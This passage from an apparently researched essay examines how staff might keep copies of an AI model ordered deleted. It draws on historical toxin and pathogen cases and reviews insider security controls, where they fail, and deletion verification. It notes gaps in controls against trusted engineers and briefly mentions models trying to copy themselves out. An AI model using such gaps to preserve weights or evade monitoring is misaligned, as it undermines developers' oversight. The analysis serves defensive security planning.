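Sayre Stevens, who led the CIA's internal inquiry, thought the people involved were completely absorbed in the technical side of the work. He said the toxin was so valuable and so hard to extract that "they simply could not bear to have it destroyed". William Colby, the CIA's director in 1975, accepted this explanation, and Time's *Of Dart Guns and Poisons* attributes almost the same words to him. According to Time, it took 100 pounds of shellfish to produce one gram, so the 11 grams would have taken about half a tonne.

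Gordon had not made the toxin, though his wish to save it resembles the attachment people feel to things they have made. In the Church Committee's *Testimony of Nathan Gordon*, he says that he joined the CIA in October 1967, and that the 5 grams had been on the list of stocks for many years before that. He never opened the containers, and the years of "hard, costly research" he spoke of were other people's. His case suggests that people may want to save a system they did not build, just because they are in charge of it and know how much work and money went into it.

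Colby reported that a retired branch chief, whom he did not name but whose description fits Gordon, had said it made no sense to destroy the toxin when there would be no future source of it. Gordon told the senators that the toxin could also be useful in medical research, for example on immunisation, but nobody at the CIA did any research with it in the five years it was in the vault.

In an earlier deposition, Gordon agreed that his staff had also talked about a new president or official who might want such a substance to kill people, though he called the conversation philosophical. If that possibility influenced them, they were keeping an option open for a future government after the current one had deliberately closed it. Stevens's explanation leaves out this conversation and makes the decision sound more innocent than it may have been.

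The toxin did have scientific value. After the CIA announced the find, academic centres asked Colby not to destroy it, because researchers had difficulty getting any. The centres could have asked in 1970 if they had known it existed. By hiding the toxin, Gordon's staff kept it from the scientists who could have used it for the research that he said justified saving it.

### Had anyone told them to destroy it?

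Gordon said in his defense that he had never received an order to destroy the toxin. He thought Nixon's ban applied to the Defense Department's biological weapons, not to the CIA, and he and his two colleagues considered shellfish toxin a chemical. That view had some scientific basis, because a toxin is not alive, and Nixon's announcement also described toxins as chemical substances.

But the announcement had addressed this question. Senator Walter Mondale read out passages showing that the ban covered toxins whether they came from living organisms or chemical synthesis, and that a memorandum confirming this had gone to the CIA's director. Gordon replied that he had never seen the memorandum. Schantz was not sure he had seen the document itself either, but somebody at the Defense Department had explained its contents to him. He told the Church Committee there was "no question whatsoever"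 that it covered shellfish toxin.

Gordon's draft memorandum is harder to reconcile with his defence. It listed the shellfish toxin, and he confirmed that he had known the Army was about to destroy the toxin. According to Senator Walter Huddleston, the memorandum also mentioned a clarification that Nixon's order applied to the CIA. Gordon could answer that he had needed permission for the dozen or so other agents on the list. Yet he conceded that the toxin was a "gray area", which was a reason to ask Gottlieb again when the Army telephoned.

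His superiors had made the excuse easier to give. Time reported that Helms recalled giving an oral order to destroy the stockpile, and Mondale complained that nobody could find a document passing the order on. The committee's lawyer recalled Helms testifying that the presidential document was too secret to show to lower-level employees, including those who worked on biological weapons.

The hearings contain two versions of what Gordon was told. In Colby's, Gordon already had the toxin when his superior told him to have Fort Detrick destroy the CIA's materials. He passed on the order but left out the toxin, which was no longer at Fort Detrick. In Gordon's, he had already closed the project when the Army offered him the toxin. If Colby's version is right, Gordon carried out the order so narrowly that he defeated its purpose. In his own version, he seems more to have accepted the toxin without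 asking whether he was allowed to. It is hard to tell which version is right without a written order or a receipt.

The quantities were also unclear. Senator Richard Schweiker pointed out that the CIA's list showed 5.2 grams and the Army's inventory 2.8 grams. Even if both stocks had ended up in the vault, Colby could not explain about 3 of the 11 grams. Gordon, who had never inventoried the vault, said he had learned only in 1975 that he had received more than the CIA's 5 grams. When the Church Committee asked a Defense Department official why none of the department's inventories showed 11 grams, he answered that there was a question of dates.

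Nobody at the CIA had checked whether the toxin was gone. The Army was destroying its own biological agents at Fort Detrick with great ceremony. It repeated the process three or four times, much of it in public, to convince Americans and other countries that the ban was real. But somebody had already carried a few bottles out of the building, and people couldn't learn that by watching the destruction.

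Poor records explain why the toxin stayed hidden for five years. People kept it because it was valuable, and the vague order gave them an excuse. The evidence on motive comes mainly from Gordon, who was defending his conduct, and from CIA officials who had reason to blame a few middle-ranking employees. But even by Gordon's account, three people kept the stock because they thought it was too valuable to lose, and they did not tell anyone who could overrule them.

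The CIA found the toxin because Colby had repeatedly told employees to report any questionable activity in the agency's past. An officer who was not directly involved mentioned the Fort Detrick project, and Stevens began looking into it. Colby said nobody tried to conceal the toxin once Stevens asked the right questions. A company that suspects its staff have kept copies of a model might learn more by asking them than by searching, especially if those who kept one don't think they did anything wrong. But Colby admitted he could not be absolutely sure that no other officer had put something aside.

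### A smallpox laboratory with a closing date

A laboratory can also cause harm by complying with a deadline. In 1978, smallpox researchers at the University of Birmingham were working towards an agreed date for closing their laboratory when a woman on the floor above caught the disease and died.

Smallpox had by then disappeared everywhere else, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. The World Health Organization (WHO), which ran the eradication campaign, wanted to limit the virus to five centres worldwide to reduce the risk of laboratory accidents. Henry Bedson, the virologist in charge at Birmingham, asked WHO in March 1977 to make his laboratory an official centre. WHO refused in September. Bedson then proposed to stop all smallpox work by the end of 1978, and WHO agreed. It valued his research, which aimed to distinguish smallpox from similar animal viruses that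 might start new outbreaks.

The British government asked a panel under the microbiologist R. A. Shooter to investigate the outbreak. *Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox Occurrence* (Shooter, 1980) describes how the work intensified in the laboratory's last year, after Bedson obtained 22 more strains of the virus from a London laboratory in May 1978. The pace and scale of the work rose, perhaps as much as tenfold, and the staff seem to have felt "a sense of urgency" to finish before the year ended. The deadline was not the only cause of the increase. Work with the virus had already tripled by March 1977, before WHO's refusal, because a new method required more of it.

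The closing date also became a reason not to spend money on safety. In March 1978 Bedson told WHO that bringing the laboratory up to WHO standards would be expensive and "quite unjustified" when the work was about to end. WHO's inspectors visited on 4 May and reported "considerable reservations", but WHO let the work continue. Shooter thought the importance of the research and the approaching end date both influenced this decision. In June Bedson assured WHO that his operations had been shrinking for years, but the investigation found that this was untrue.

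On 1 August WHO wrote again, passing on an inspector's view that the laboratory should either meet the standard or stop working with the virus as soon as possible. Bedson had been on holiday and did not receive the letter until 24 August. The same day he analysed samples from Janet Parker, a 40-year-old medical photographer, and confirmed that she had smallpox, as Medical Independent's *On the results of laboratory accidents* (2021) recounts. Parker died on 11 September, a few days after Bedson had taken his own life. Her mother caught the disease and recovered.

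Parker's virus was indistinguishable from a strain called Abid. That strain had arrived from London on 26 May, and Bedson's staff had handled it on 24 and 25 July. Shooter concluded that Parker's virus came from the laboratory. Staff there had worked with infected dishes on an open bench, sometimes 90 in a session, because the safety cabinet was too small. They also walked between rooms in the gloves and gowns they had worn to handle the virus.

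It is less clear how the virus reached Parker, who had apparently never entered the laboratory. Shooter's panel thought air had most likely carried it up a service duct to a room where she often telephoned suppliers. She had placed an unusually large number of orders on 25 July. But the panel could not rule out that a visitor to the laboratory had carried the virus to her on hands or clothing.

Safety regulators prosecuted the university. In 1979 the social services secretary, David Ennals, told Parliament that the case was still delaying publication of the official report, according to Hansard's *Smallpox (Birmingham)*. The magistrates dismissed the case and did not make their reasons public. When the government published the report in July 1980, Ennals's successor warned in a foreword that how the infection occurred "remained unexplained". The university maintained that it was not at fault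 at all and that much of the report was substantially wrong.

The matching strain and the absence of smallpox anywhere else are strong evidence that the virus came from Bedson's laboratory, so the dispute is mainly about how it escaped and who was to blame. The evidence that the deadline caused the accident is weaker, since staff could have had the same careless habits without it. Shooter connects those habits with the new methods and larger quantities, and says they culminated in the rushed work of early summer 1978.

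Bedson suggested the closing date himself, and WHO approved it. He did not defy an order to destroy anything, but he failed to tell the British authorities about changes in his staff and work, even though they had asked him to seek fresh approval for them.

A company that announces a deletion date for an AI model could create similar pressures. Researchers would have reason to run every experiment they could in the remaining weeks, and might copy the model to more machines to fit them in. Managers might not want to pay for better security for a model that will soon be deleted. The company could reduce both risks by moving the weights to isolated storage before it announces the date, and by deciding which last experiments to allow.

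### Vials that nobody remembered

On 1 July 2014, scientists preparing to move a laboratory on the campus of the US National Institutes of Health in Bethesda, Maryland, found six old vials of smallpox virus in a storage room. The vials apparently dated from the 1950s and lay among more than 300 containers of other biological material. The Food and Drug Administration had run the laboratory since 1972. Tests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) showed that the virus in at least two of the vials could still grow. The CDC destroyed all six in February 2015 in front of World Health Organization observers.

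Nobody seems to have hidden the smallpox vials. Scientists could lawfully keep the virus when the vials were packed in the 1950s. By the time WHO asked laboratories to destroy their stocks or hand them over, the people who knew about the vials had probably left. For about three decades, US officials sincerely but wrongly told the world that the country's only smallpox virus was at the CDC in Atlanta.

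The same could easily happen with a model. A researcher may save a checkpoint under an uninformative name and then change jobs, and an automatic backup may preserve the file for years. If someone finds it after the company has announced that it deleted the model, it will look as if somebody defied the order, but the company may simply not have known that the copy existed.

Labels can also be wrong. In 2021 a worker at a Merck facility in Pennsylvania found frozen vials marked "smallpox", but the CDC determined that they contained vaccinia, the much milder virus used in the vaccine.

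### Why the official smallpox stocks still exist

After the Birmingham outbreak, other laboratories gave up their smallpox virus until only two official collections remained, one at the CDC in Atlanta and the other in Russia, now at the Vector institute in Siberia. In 1986, WHO's advisers recommended destroying both collections. WHO planned the destruction for the end of 1993, then June 1995, then June 1999, and postponed it each time.

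In 1999 the World Health Assembly, WHO's decision-making body, authorised the two laboratories to keep the virus temporarily for research. In 2002 it extended the permission without a fixed end date. It reaffirmed in 2011 that the stocks should eventually be destroyed, but its members could not agree on a date then or in 2014. In 2024 both collections still existed, with no date set for destroying them.

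Supporters of keeping the virus say scientists need it to test drugs, vaccines and diagnostic methods in case somebody releases smallpox deliberately. The United States approved the first drug against the disease, tecovirimat, in 2018. Opponents reply that any stock can escape or fall into the wrong hands, and that most of the essential research is finished. They also suspect that scientists will always find another useful experiment to do with the virus.

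Advances in genetics have complicated the argument. The genome of smallpox is public, and in 2017 Canadian researchers reported that they had built horsepox, a related virus, from pieces of synthetic DNA. Some people conclude that destroying the vials would achieve little, because a skilled laboratory could recreate the virus. Others are less worried about losing the vials, because scientists could recreate the virus if they needed it. The choice depends on whether people worry more about an accident in an official laboratory or about being unprepared for an attack.

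The reasons for keeping the virus are much like Gordon's, which were the cost of the material, its use in medical research and a possible future need. But governments know where the two collections are, WHO inspects the laboratories, and the Assembly can reverse its decision. Researchers who want to save a model could propose a similar arrangement, such as keeping one guarded copy and setting a date to review the decision. They would have to accept that the review might go against them. Those who want the model deleted could fairly object that the temporary delay in destroying the smallpox virus has lasted for decades.

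### When laboratories complied

The influenza recall of 2005 shows that thousands of laboratories can destroy a dangerous sample quickly. A contractor had put live H2N2 influenza into some of the test kits that the College of American Pathologists uses for exercises in identifying unknown samples. This virus caused the 1957 pandemic, which killed at least a million people, and most younger people had no immunity to it because it had not circulated since 1968. The kits went to more than 3,700 laboratories in 18 countries, most of them in the United States.

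A Canadian laboratory identified the strain in late March 2005. On 8 April the College asked all recipients to destroy the samples and confirm their destruction. Nearly all had complied before the end of the month. Packages for Lebanon and Mexico had gone missing in transit, and officials had to trace them. There were no reports of anyone catching the virus.

The College had advantages that a company deleting its main model would lack. It had a list of everyone who should have received a kit. The recipients had not made the samples and had no particular use for them, since any other influenza virus would have worked for the exercise. Most had not known what the samples were. The count still relied on laboratories telling the truth, because the totals would have looked the same if one of them had kept a sample and reported that it was gone.

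Scientists had more to lose when they gave up their stocks of the virus that causes rinderpest, a disease that killed cattle and caused famines. In 2011 rinderpest became the second disease, after smallpox, to be eradicated. International bodies then asked countries to destroy their remaining stocks or move them to a few approved laboratories. The Pirbright Institute in England, which had one of the largest collections, destroyed more than 3,000 vials in 2019.

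Before destroying its samples, Pirbright sequenced their genomes so its researchers could keep studying how the strains differed and how the virus had evolved. This probably made the loss easier to accept. The destruction was also not entirely final, because several other approved laboratories still had the virus and somebody might one day use a sequence to rebuild it. Destroying samples after sequencing them therefore protects better against an accident with a vial than against a well-equipped laboratory that wants to recreate the virus.

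### From freezers to model weights

In these cases, people complied more easily when they had a substitute for what they were giving up. Influenza laboratories could use other samples, and Pirbright had genetic sequences. Gordon, however, believed there would be no further source of shellfish toxin, and supporters of keeping the smallpox stocks say nothing can fully replace live virus. The pattern is plausible, but it rests on very few cases and leaves out any laboratory that secretly kept a vial and was never caught.

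AI companies would struggle to offer researchers an equivalent of Pirbright's sequences, because a model's weights are themselves information, and a full record of them is another copy. A company could keep test results, records of conversations and a description of how it trained the model. These would satisfy some researchers, but not those who want to study what happens inside the model. If the company also kept the training data and code, it could build a similar model later, which would defeat the purpose if it had deleted the original for being too dangerous to exist.

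Just as Gordon argued about whether a toxin is a chemical, an engineer told to delete a model could claim that the order did not cover a smaller model trained on its answers. The company can settle such questions in the order and tell staff whom to ask about anything it has missed. The order must also reach the people who have the files, even if the reasons for it are secret.

An inventory is less useful for model weights than it would have been for the toxin. Sending bottles to the CIA reduced the stock at Fort Detrick, so anyone who had weighed it before and after would have found some missing. An engineer who copies a model leaves the original in place. The company can then list every copy it knows about, have a witness watch each deletion, and find nothing missing, but proving that no other copy exists is much harder.

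Viruses fall between toxins and AI model weights in how easily they can be copied. Gordon's 11 grams of toxin could not multiply, but a laboratory can grow more virus from a small sample and give some away without losing its own, so checking for missing vials won't reliably show whether any was shared. Growing smallpox took eggs or cell cultures, incubators and vaccinated staff, and the virus can change as it multiplies. Anyone with a large enough drive can copy weights, and every copy is identical.

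A secret stock of virus can also infect the person hiding it, and it usually needs a freezer. Laboratories can vet the few people who have access to that freezer. A drive holding a copy of an AI system can be kept in a drawer and poses no danger to its owner, so an engineer is less likely to give it up out of fear.

Unlike the freezers of 1970, computers can record what people copy from them. The toxin reached the CIA's vault by hand, and five years later Colby could find no record of who had authorised its removal from Fort Detrick. By contrast, xAI accused Li on the basis of its security logs. Such logs help only if they cover that kind of copying and somebody reads them.

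## What stops an AI company's staff from copying a model?

To keep a copy of a model, an employee has to get access to the weights and store them somewhere the company won't look. AI companies try to make both steps difficult, but they have designed most of their controls to stop thieves. These controls work less well against an engineer who handles the weights every day and believes that deleting them is wrong.

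### Fewer people, and nobody alone

The simplest control is to let fewer people access the weights. RAND, a US research institute, recommended this to AI companies in 2024. The same year, Anthropic said it planned to give researchers tools for running experiments without direct access to the weights. According to *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, developers still sometimes keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though the speaker expects this to become rarer.

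Restricting access to a model's weights stops everyone without access from copying them, including hackers who take over the account of someone without access. The restrictions mainly hinder researchers who study what happens inside a model, because they need to read and change the weights. Some of them work on safety, so a company that restricts access too much may learn less about whether its model is dangerous.

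A company can require two-party authorisation for employees who still need access to a model's weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a system in which an employee has to identify themselves with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. This makes it hard for a hacker with one employee's stolen password, or an employee with no plausible reason for access, to get the weights.

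A rule that a second person must approve access to a model may not stop an engineer who has a real task, because the approver would normally find the reason plausible and say yes. The approver may not watch what the engineer does with the access. A close colleague who helped build the same model might also sympathise with someone who wants to save it, so the company should choose the approver, preferably from another team. Stricter versions, in which the second person inspects every command, give more protection but can take up two people's time for one person's work.

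### Making weights hard to move or read

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. If the company lets no more than 10 gigabytes leave per day, copying out the whole model would take 100 days, or 200 days at two bytes per weight. The delay grows with the size of the file, so the limit protects large models best, but it is useful only if somebody notices the unusual traffic in time.

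In 2025 Anthropic introduced egress limits, which cap how fast data can leave its systems, and called them preliminary and somewhat experimental. It hoped to lower them over time until a thief who had broken into much of its network would still find it very hard to remove a model before the company noticed. Setting the limits had already forced the company to find out how data was getting out. Researchers who need to move large files for ordinary reasons have to wait or ask for an exception. Anthropic said it still had to reduce exceptions and bypasses to its controls. Besides egress limits, a company needs access rules, physical security and people who respond to alerts.

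Encryption protects stored weights, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model, and an administrator of that computer may then be able to read them. Confidential computing uses hardware that decrypts the weights only inside a protected area and releases the key only to approved software. This should stop a data-centre technician or a cloud company's employee. It could also stop one of the developer's own engineers, unless that engineer can change which software is approved. Confidential computing also limits how freely researchers can inspect a running model to find out why it failed.

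This protection is still being developed for large AI systems. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society where progress in AI security mattered most. Confidential computing ranked fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights, which would still have to be designed and built, ranked eighth.

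### Watching for copies

Logging records who opened which files and where data went. It doesn't prevent copying, but it can deter people who expect to be caught, and it helps investigators afterwards. Anthropic collects security logs in one place, analyses them automatically and sets traps for intruders. Its 2024 plans for these traps included fake model weights, which nobody has a legitimate reason to open.

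This kind of trap should catch a stranger searching the network more easily than a builder who knows where the real files are. Logs also record a lot of innocent copying, since engineers move checkpoints between machines as part of their work. An analyst may see that an engineer copied a model but be unable to tell whether the copy was for an experiment.

Companies can focus their monitoring on the people most likely to take something. In *A Pattern for Increased Monitoring for Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders*, Moore, Hanley and Mundie (2012) proposed closer review of staff who are about to leave, because well over half the thieves in the CERT cases took at least some material within 30 days of their departure. Under this proposal, HR tells IT as soon as somebody resigns. IT reviews that person's activity during the last 30 days of employment and reports anything suspicious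 to whoever is responsible for the data, and managers can raise it at the exit interview. The company keeps at least 30 days of logs so that it can still do the review if an employee leaves without notice.

A review that starts when an employee resigns and covers the previous 30 days could have caught the copying in one of the two best-documented AI cases, but not the other. xAI says that Xuechen Li copied its files three days before he resigned, so the review could have found the copying before he left. The company says it noticed only after he had gone. Linwei Ding finished the original copying at Google about eight months before he resigned, so the review would have missed it.

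Resignation is also the wrong trigger for a closer review of someone who wants to save a model from deletion, because that person may have no plans to leave. A company could instead begin the review when managers start to discuss deleting the model, and also check activity from before then. Waiting until the deletion is announced may be too late, because the people closest to the model will probably have heard rumours by then.

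Moore and colleagues list several drawbacks of reviewing departing staff, including the expense, the intrusion on employees' privacy and the lost work time. They recommend that companies get employees' consent to monitoring when hiring them and treat everyone consistently. They add that the person who reads the logs has to be trustworthy. At an AI company, that person may own company shares and have views about the model too.

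### RAND's five levels

Companies often compare their protections using a five-level scale from a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professional criminals who make a moderate effort. Level 3 should stop cybercrime gangs and insiders. Level 4 should stop routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 should stop those states' top-priority operations. The report identified 38 distinct attack methods and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

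The scale sorts attackers mainly by their skill and resources, which works for hackers but less well for insiders. A cleaner and the engineer who runs the storage system are both insiders. The engineer has no more money than the cleaner, but may be able to do something that would take a foreign intelligence service years. A company that has reached level 3 should have real protection against insiders in general, but its most trusted engineers may still be able to copy a model.

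Nobody could fully protect the weights of the most advanced models when the scale appeared. SecurityWeek reported in 2024 that RAND considered it infeasible to protect a model connected to the internet from the most capable attackers. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* has since proposed a national programme to reach the top level, with personnel security as one of its five areas of work. A first version of detailed requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in 2026. Neither document establishes that any company has reached level 5.

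Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced more than 100 new security controls and that 5.2 per cent of its employees worked on security or related tasks. It also hired outsiders to attack its systems, but its report doesn't give figures on how often they reached the model's weights. The success rate of testers acting as disloyal engineers would be a much better measure of how well the controls work than the number of controls, which shows how much effort a company has made.

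RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies a similar five-level scale to the methods and know-how behind AI systems, and identifies 44 ways of attacking them. An employee can reveal some of these insights in a short conversation. An engineer who wants to save a method or pass it on to other scientists may need only this knowledge, and no control on the weights will stop them. But someone who thinks a particular model is a person would need that model's weights to save it.

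### Which insiders do companies promise to guard against?

Anthropic's commitments are the most detailed, and a change to them in May 2025 caused a dispute about insiders. The company's ASL-3 security standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" (such as an employee working for a foreign intelligence service) from the threats it covered. About a week before launching Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the stricter ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, whether or not a state was involved.

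Under the new wording, anyone who had or could request access to systems that process model weights counted as a sophisticated insider. That included every engineer who could carry out a deletion order, even one with no talent for deception.

Critics objected that outsiders couldn't tell how many people this excluded. If "systems that process model weights" included most research computers, the exclusion could cover a large share of the technical staff. They also said that hackers often break in through an employee's account, so a company that isn't secure against its own engineers may not be secure against criminals either. Because of the timing, some suspected that Anthropic had lowered the standard after finding it couldn't meet it. That is possible, but the public evidence doesn't establish it, and the company might have met the old standard with temporary measures.

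Anthropic argued in the policy's list of changes that large numbers of people were more likely to get help with weapons by tricking a model past its safeguards than from a stolen model. Its main concern about models that could automate a junior researcher's work was that they might sabotage the company from within. Critics answered that stolen models could still spread widely and help a less careful developer speed up its own research. The critics seem right about models that can do much of that research, but their concern seems less pressing for the models of 2025.

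Anthropic did build some protection against the people it had excluded, since two-party authorisation applies to employees who request access to weights. The change therefore concerned what the company promised, and its engineers may have faced more obstacles than the standard required.

Anthropic promises in its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. In February 2026, that standard still did not cover sophisticated insiders. Anthropic wrote in a risk report that month, quoted by Delaney and colleagues, that defending against them would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". This reason is franker than those given in 2025, which presented the exclusion as a judgement about risk.

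Once AI can automate the work of its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, Anthropic plans to log all critical work on AI development and have AI systems search the logs for, among other things, worrying behaviour by employees. It calls this "eyes on everything". It also recommends that, at that stage, every leading developer show that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not greatly increase the risk of a catastrophe, and that the controls bind everyone, including the chief executive. Anthropic says it can't commit to these industry-wide recommendations on its own.

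GovAI counts 11 other companies that have adopted safety frameworks since Anthropic published its first in 2023. OpenAI's framework says that safeguards must withstand malicious actors "either internal or external", as Delaney and colleagues quote it. This goal includes insiders in principle, but it doesn't specify how OpenAI would stop an engineer with access. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework refers directly to RAND's scale, recommending roughly level 2 for models that could help people make biological weapons and up to level 4 for models that could automate AI research. The scale first addresses insiders at level 3, so the level 2 recommendation does not clearly cover them.

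The three companies are hard to rank on this basis, because the precision of a company's promises may not reflect the strength of its security. Delaney and colleagues suggest figures that would allow a better comparison, such as how many employees and contractors can access the weights, including those of retired models that are still highly capable. They want companies to give these figures to regulators in confidence, because details of the defences could help a malicious employee.

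### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most capable models to protect those models against insiders. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign still have to show another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Delaney and colleagues note that the Code's section on insider threats covers models that try to copy themselves out of the company. Its measures against human insiders include background checks on staff and contractors who could get access to unreleased weights. Signatories are also supposed to keep a secure register of every device and location where such weights are stored. An accurate register would be very useful to someone ordered to delete a model.

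California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they prevent people inside or outside the company from transferring unreleased model weights without authorisation. As Delaney and colleagues observe, the law sets no minimum standard for the framework, and New York's RAISE Act is nearly identical. A company could apparently comply by describing weak protections against its own engineers and then implementing them.

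SB 53 also sets deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents. Delaney and colleagues give these as 15 days normally and 24 hours when somebody could soon die or be badly hurt. The theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a company discovered that an engineer had quietly kept a copy, and nobody had been hurt, it would not have to report the copy under that provision.

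Both frameworks regulate the developer and give employees no duty to delete anything. An employee who disobeys mainly faces dismissal, a civil suit or prosecution for stealing trade secrets. The developer's legal duties can improve security before anyone copies a model, but they probably have little direct influence on someone who already thinks saving it is worth a prison sentence.

### Vetting people who handle deadly pathogens

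Companies can also try to choose trustworthy people. The United States has more than two decades of experience doing this in laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens.

In autumn 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Congress soon barred several groups, including people convicted of serious crimes, from handling the pathogens and toxins on a government list. A 2002 law required laboratories to register and the FBI to check everyone who would have access to the listed agents. The FBI searches criminal, immigration and other records for disqualifying facts.

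That check would probably not have stopped the man the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters. Bruce Ivins was a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines for two decades at Fort Detrick, the Army site that once stored the CIA's shellfish toxin. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores had come from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was a respected expert whose job required him to be in the laboratory. The Justice Department suggested that his motive was fear for the vaccine programme to which he had devoted his career.

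The Ivins case influenced a second layer of vetting, which took effect in 2013 and applies to the most dangerous materials, including anthrax, Ebola and smallpox. Each laboratory must assess whether a person is suitable before giving them access, and keep assessing them afterwards. It can check references and qualifications and interview the applicant. People with access must report any problems, their own or their colleagues', that could affect safety or security. The laboratory trains them to do this and can suspend someone's access while it looks into a report. The regulations leave most of the details to the laboratory.

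Continuing assessment makes sense because people change after they are hired, and colleagues may notice a change before it appears in any database. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts that studied Ivins's medical records concluded in 2011 that his history should have disqualified him and that the information had been available. But the panel already knew whose history to examine. A laboratory has to judge its staff without knowing what they will do later, and many people have troubled periods without harming anyone.

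There is little evidence that vetting can identify a future attacker. In 2009 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, opposed a formal national reliability programme for this reason and because it feared the burden would drive scientists out of the field. No vetted worker is publicly known to have carried out a similar attack since 2013, but such attacks were already so rare that this is little evidence that vetting works.

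Any test for staff who would copy a model against orders is unreliable because such people are rare. In an invented example, 1,000 people have access to a model's weights and two of them would keep a copy against orders. A test that correctly flags 90 per cent of such people, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others, would on average flag 1.8 of the two and about 50 innocent colleagues. No known test is this accurate. The company could reasonably use the result to decide whom to talk to, but not whom to dismiss.

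Gekker and colleagues recommend adapting personnel vetting to people with access to sensitive AI capabilities. Background checks could help identify spies and people with a history of theft, but they are much less likely to identify someone who has come to believe over the past year that a model can suffer. Such a belief is not misconduct, and a company that refused to hire anyone who took the possibility seriously would lose thoughtful researchers and discourage the others from speaking openly.

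Self-reporting seems more promising. A laboratory worker going through a difficult time can say so and give up access to the freezer for a while. An AI company could similarly let an engineer say that they are too attached to a model to delete it, and give the task to somebody else without harming the engineer's career. The engineer would also have to give up access to the weights until the deletion was finished. This would work only with people who had not already decided to keep a copy.

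### The builder with legitimate access

Many of these controls depend on spotting something unusual, such as an unfamiliar device, a request with no good reason or a large transfer at night. A senior engineer who helped build the model can have good reasons for nearly everything that copying it requires. Delaney and colleagues include "misguided ideological motivations" among the reasons insiders go rogue, and advise companies to take them seriously. But a person acting on conscience may have none of the debts, grievances or contacts with competitors that investigators usually look for.

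The controls also apply unevenly. An egress limit restricts data leaving the network, so it doesn't stop someone from keeping an extra checkpoint inside it. A watermark, like the one in the leaked Mistral model, may help trace a copy that appears in public, but not one that is kept private. Two-party authorisation and logging are the most relevant to people who built the model, because they apply even to staff the company trusts.

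A company planning to delete a model could withdraw the builders' access to the weights before it announces the decision, and assign the deletion to two people who did not build the model. It could also check whether recent copying matches the experiments staff were supposed to be running. These steps would work poorly if only the builders knew where all the copies were, because the company would then need help from people it no longer trusted with the weights.

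Executives are harder to stop. A chief executive who wants to keep a model can order someone to approve the access, and the security team may report to that chief executive. Anthropic's recommendation that the controls also apply to the chief executive is therefore sensible. To be effective, such a rule would need a board or an outside body with its own access to the logs.

Monitoring can also cause some of the disloyalty it is meant to catch. According to the CERT researchers, employees who steal often do so after a disappointment, and an engineer who learns that software has been scanning all his messages may well be disappointed in his employer. People may also stop discussing their doubts about a model if they think the company will treat doubt as a warning sign. Managers would then lose their best chance of learning that somebody objects to a deletion.

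Comprehensive logs could also harm people who want to object lawfully, by helping a company find out who had contacted a regulator or collected evidence of a safety problem. A company can reduce this danger by restricting searches of the logs to specific purposes, such as tracking the movement of weights, and by recording who searches them. Monitoring the weights closely and the staff lightly would probably give most of the protection with less damage to trust, since staff are less likely to feel accused by a rule about files.

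Strict security also slows research. At the highest security levels, staff might work in offices without an internet connection and wait for a colleague to check each change they make to a model. Companies that fear being overtaken by a competitor will resist this, and their researchers will ask for exceptions. Anthropic already uses its Claude models to help review routine code changes so that engineers don't lose too much time. If a company also uses AI systems to watch for employees who might copy a model, it has to consider whether it can trust those systems when it plans to delete their predecessor or the systems themselves.

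## How can anyone check that a model has been deleted?

A company can show that it has deleted every recorded copy of a model, but it will struggle to show that no other copies exist.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which advises federal agencies on erasing data, acknowledges this limit in its guidance. In the July 2025 draft of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) warn about organisations that lose track of their storage devices. The records of such an organisation will show only that it erased particular devices, not all of them. The guidance also assumes that the organisation already knows where its sensitive information is. An AI company may not know where a model is, just as the CIA did not know where its shellfish toxin was.

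### Where copies collect

Engineers usually keep checkpoints, backups and specialised versions of a model, and may also keep compressed versions that run on cheaper hardware. Automatic backups are scheduled separately from deletions, so one made the night before a deletion may still exist months later. A specialised version usually keeps most of the original's abilities, so leaving one behind may defeat the purpose of the deletion.

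Other copies are outside the company. A cloud provider may store the same file in several data centres so that a fire in one doesn't destroy it. The developer may also have given the weights to outside evaluators who test for dangerous abilities, or to a customer with early access, like the one whose employee leaked Mistral's model. The developer can ask these partners to delete their copies but usually can't check that they have.

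Old hardware is easy to forget. Chandramouli and Hibbard point out that drives leave an organisation for repair, and that technicians swap storage between systems when something fails. A drive can also have more physical space than the user can access. In their example, a drive has 1,024 gigabytes of physical space and makes 900 available to the user, but may store the user's data anywhere in the full 1,024. Overwriting the accessible 900 gigabytes can therefore leave some of the data behind.

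### Models that US regulators ordered destroyed

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has several times made companies delete models they had trained on improperly obtained data. FTC commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter explained that companies should not profit from such data or from "any algorithm developed using it", as quoted in *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024), an overview by the law firm Mintz.

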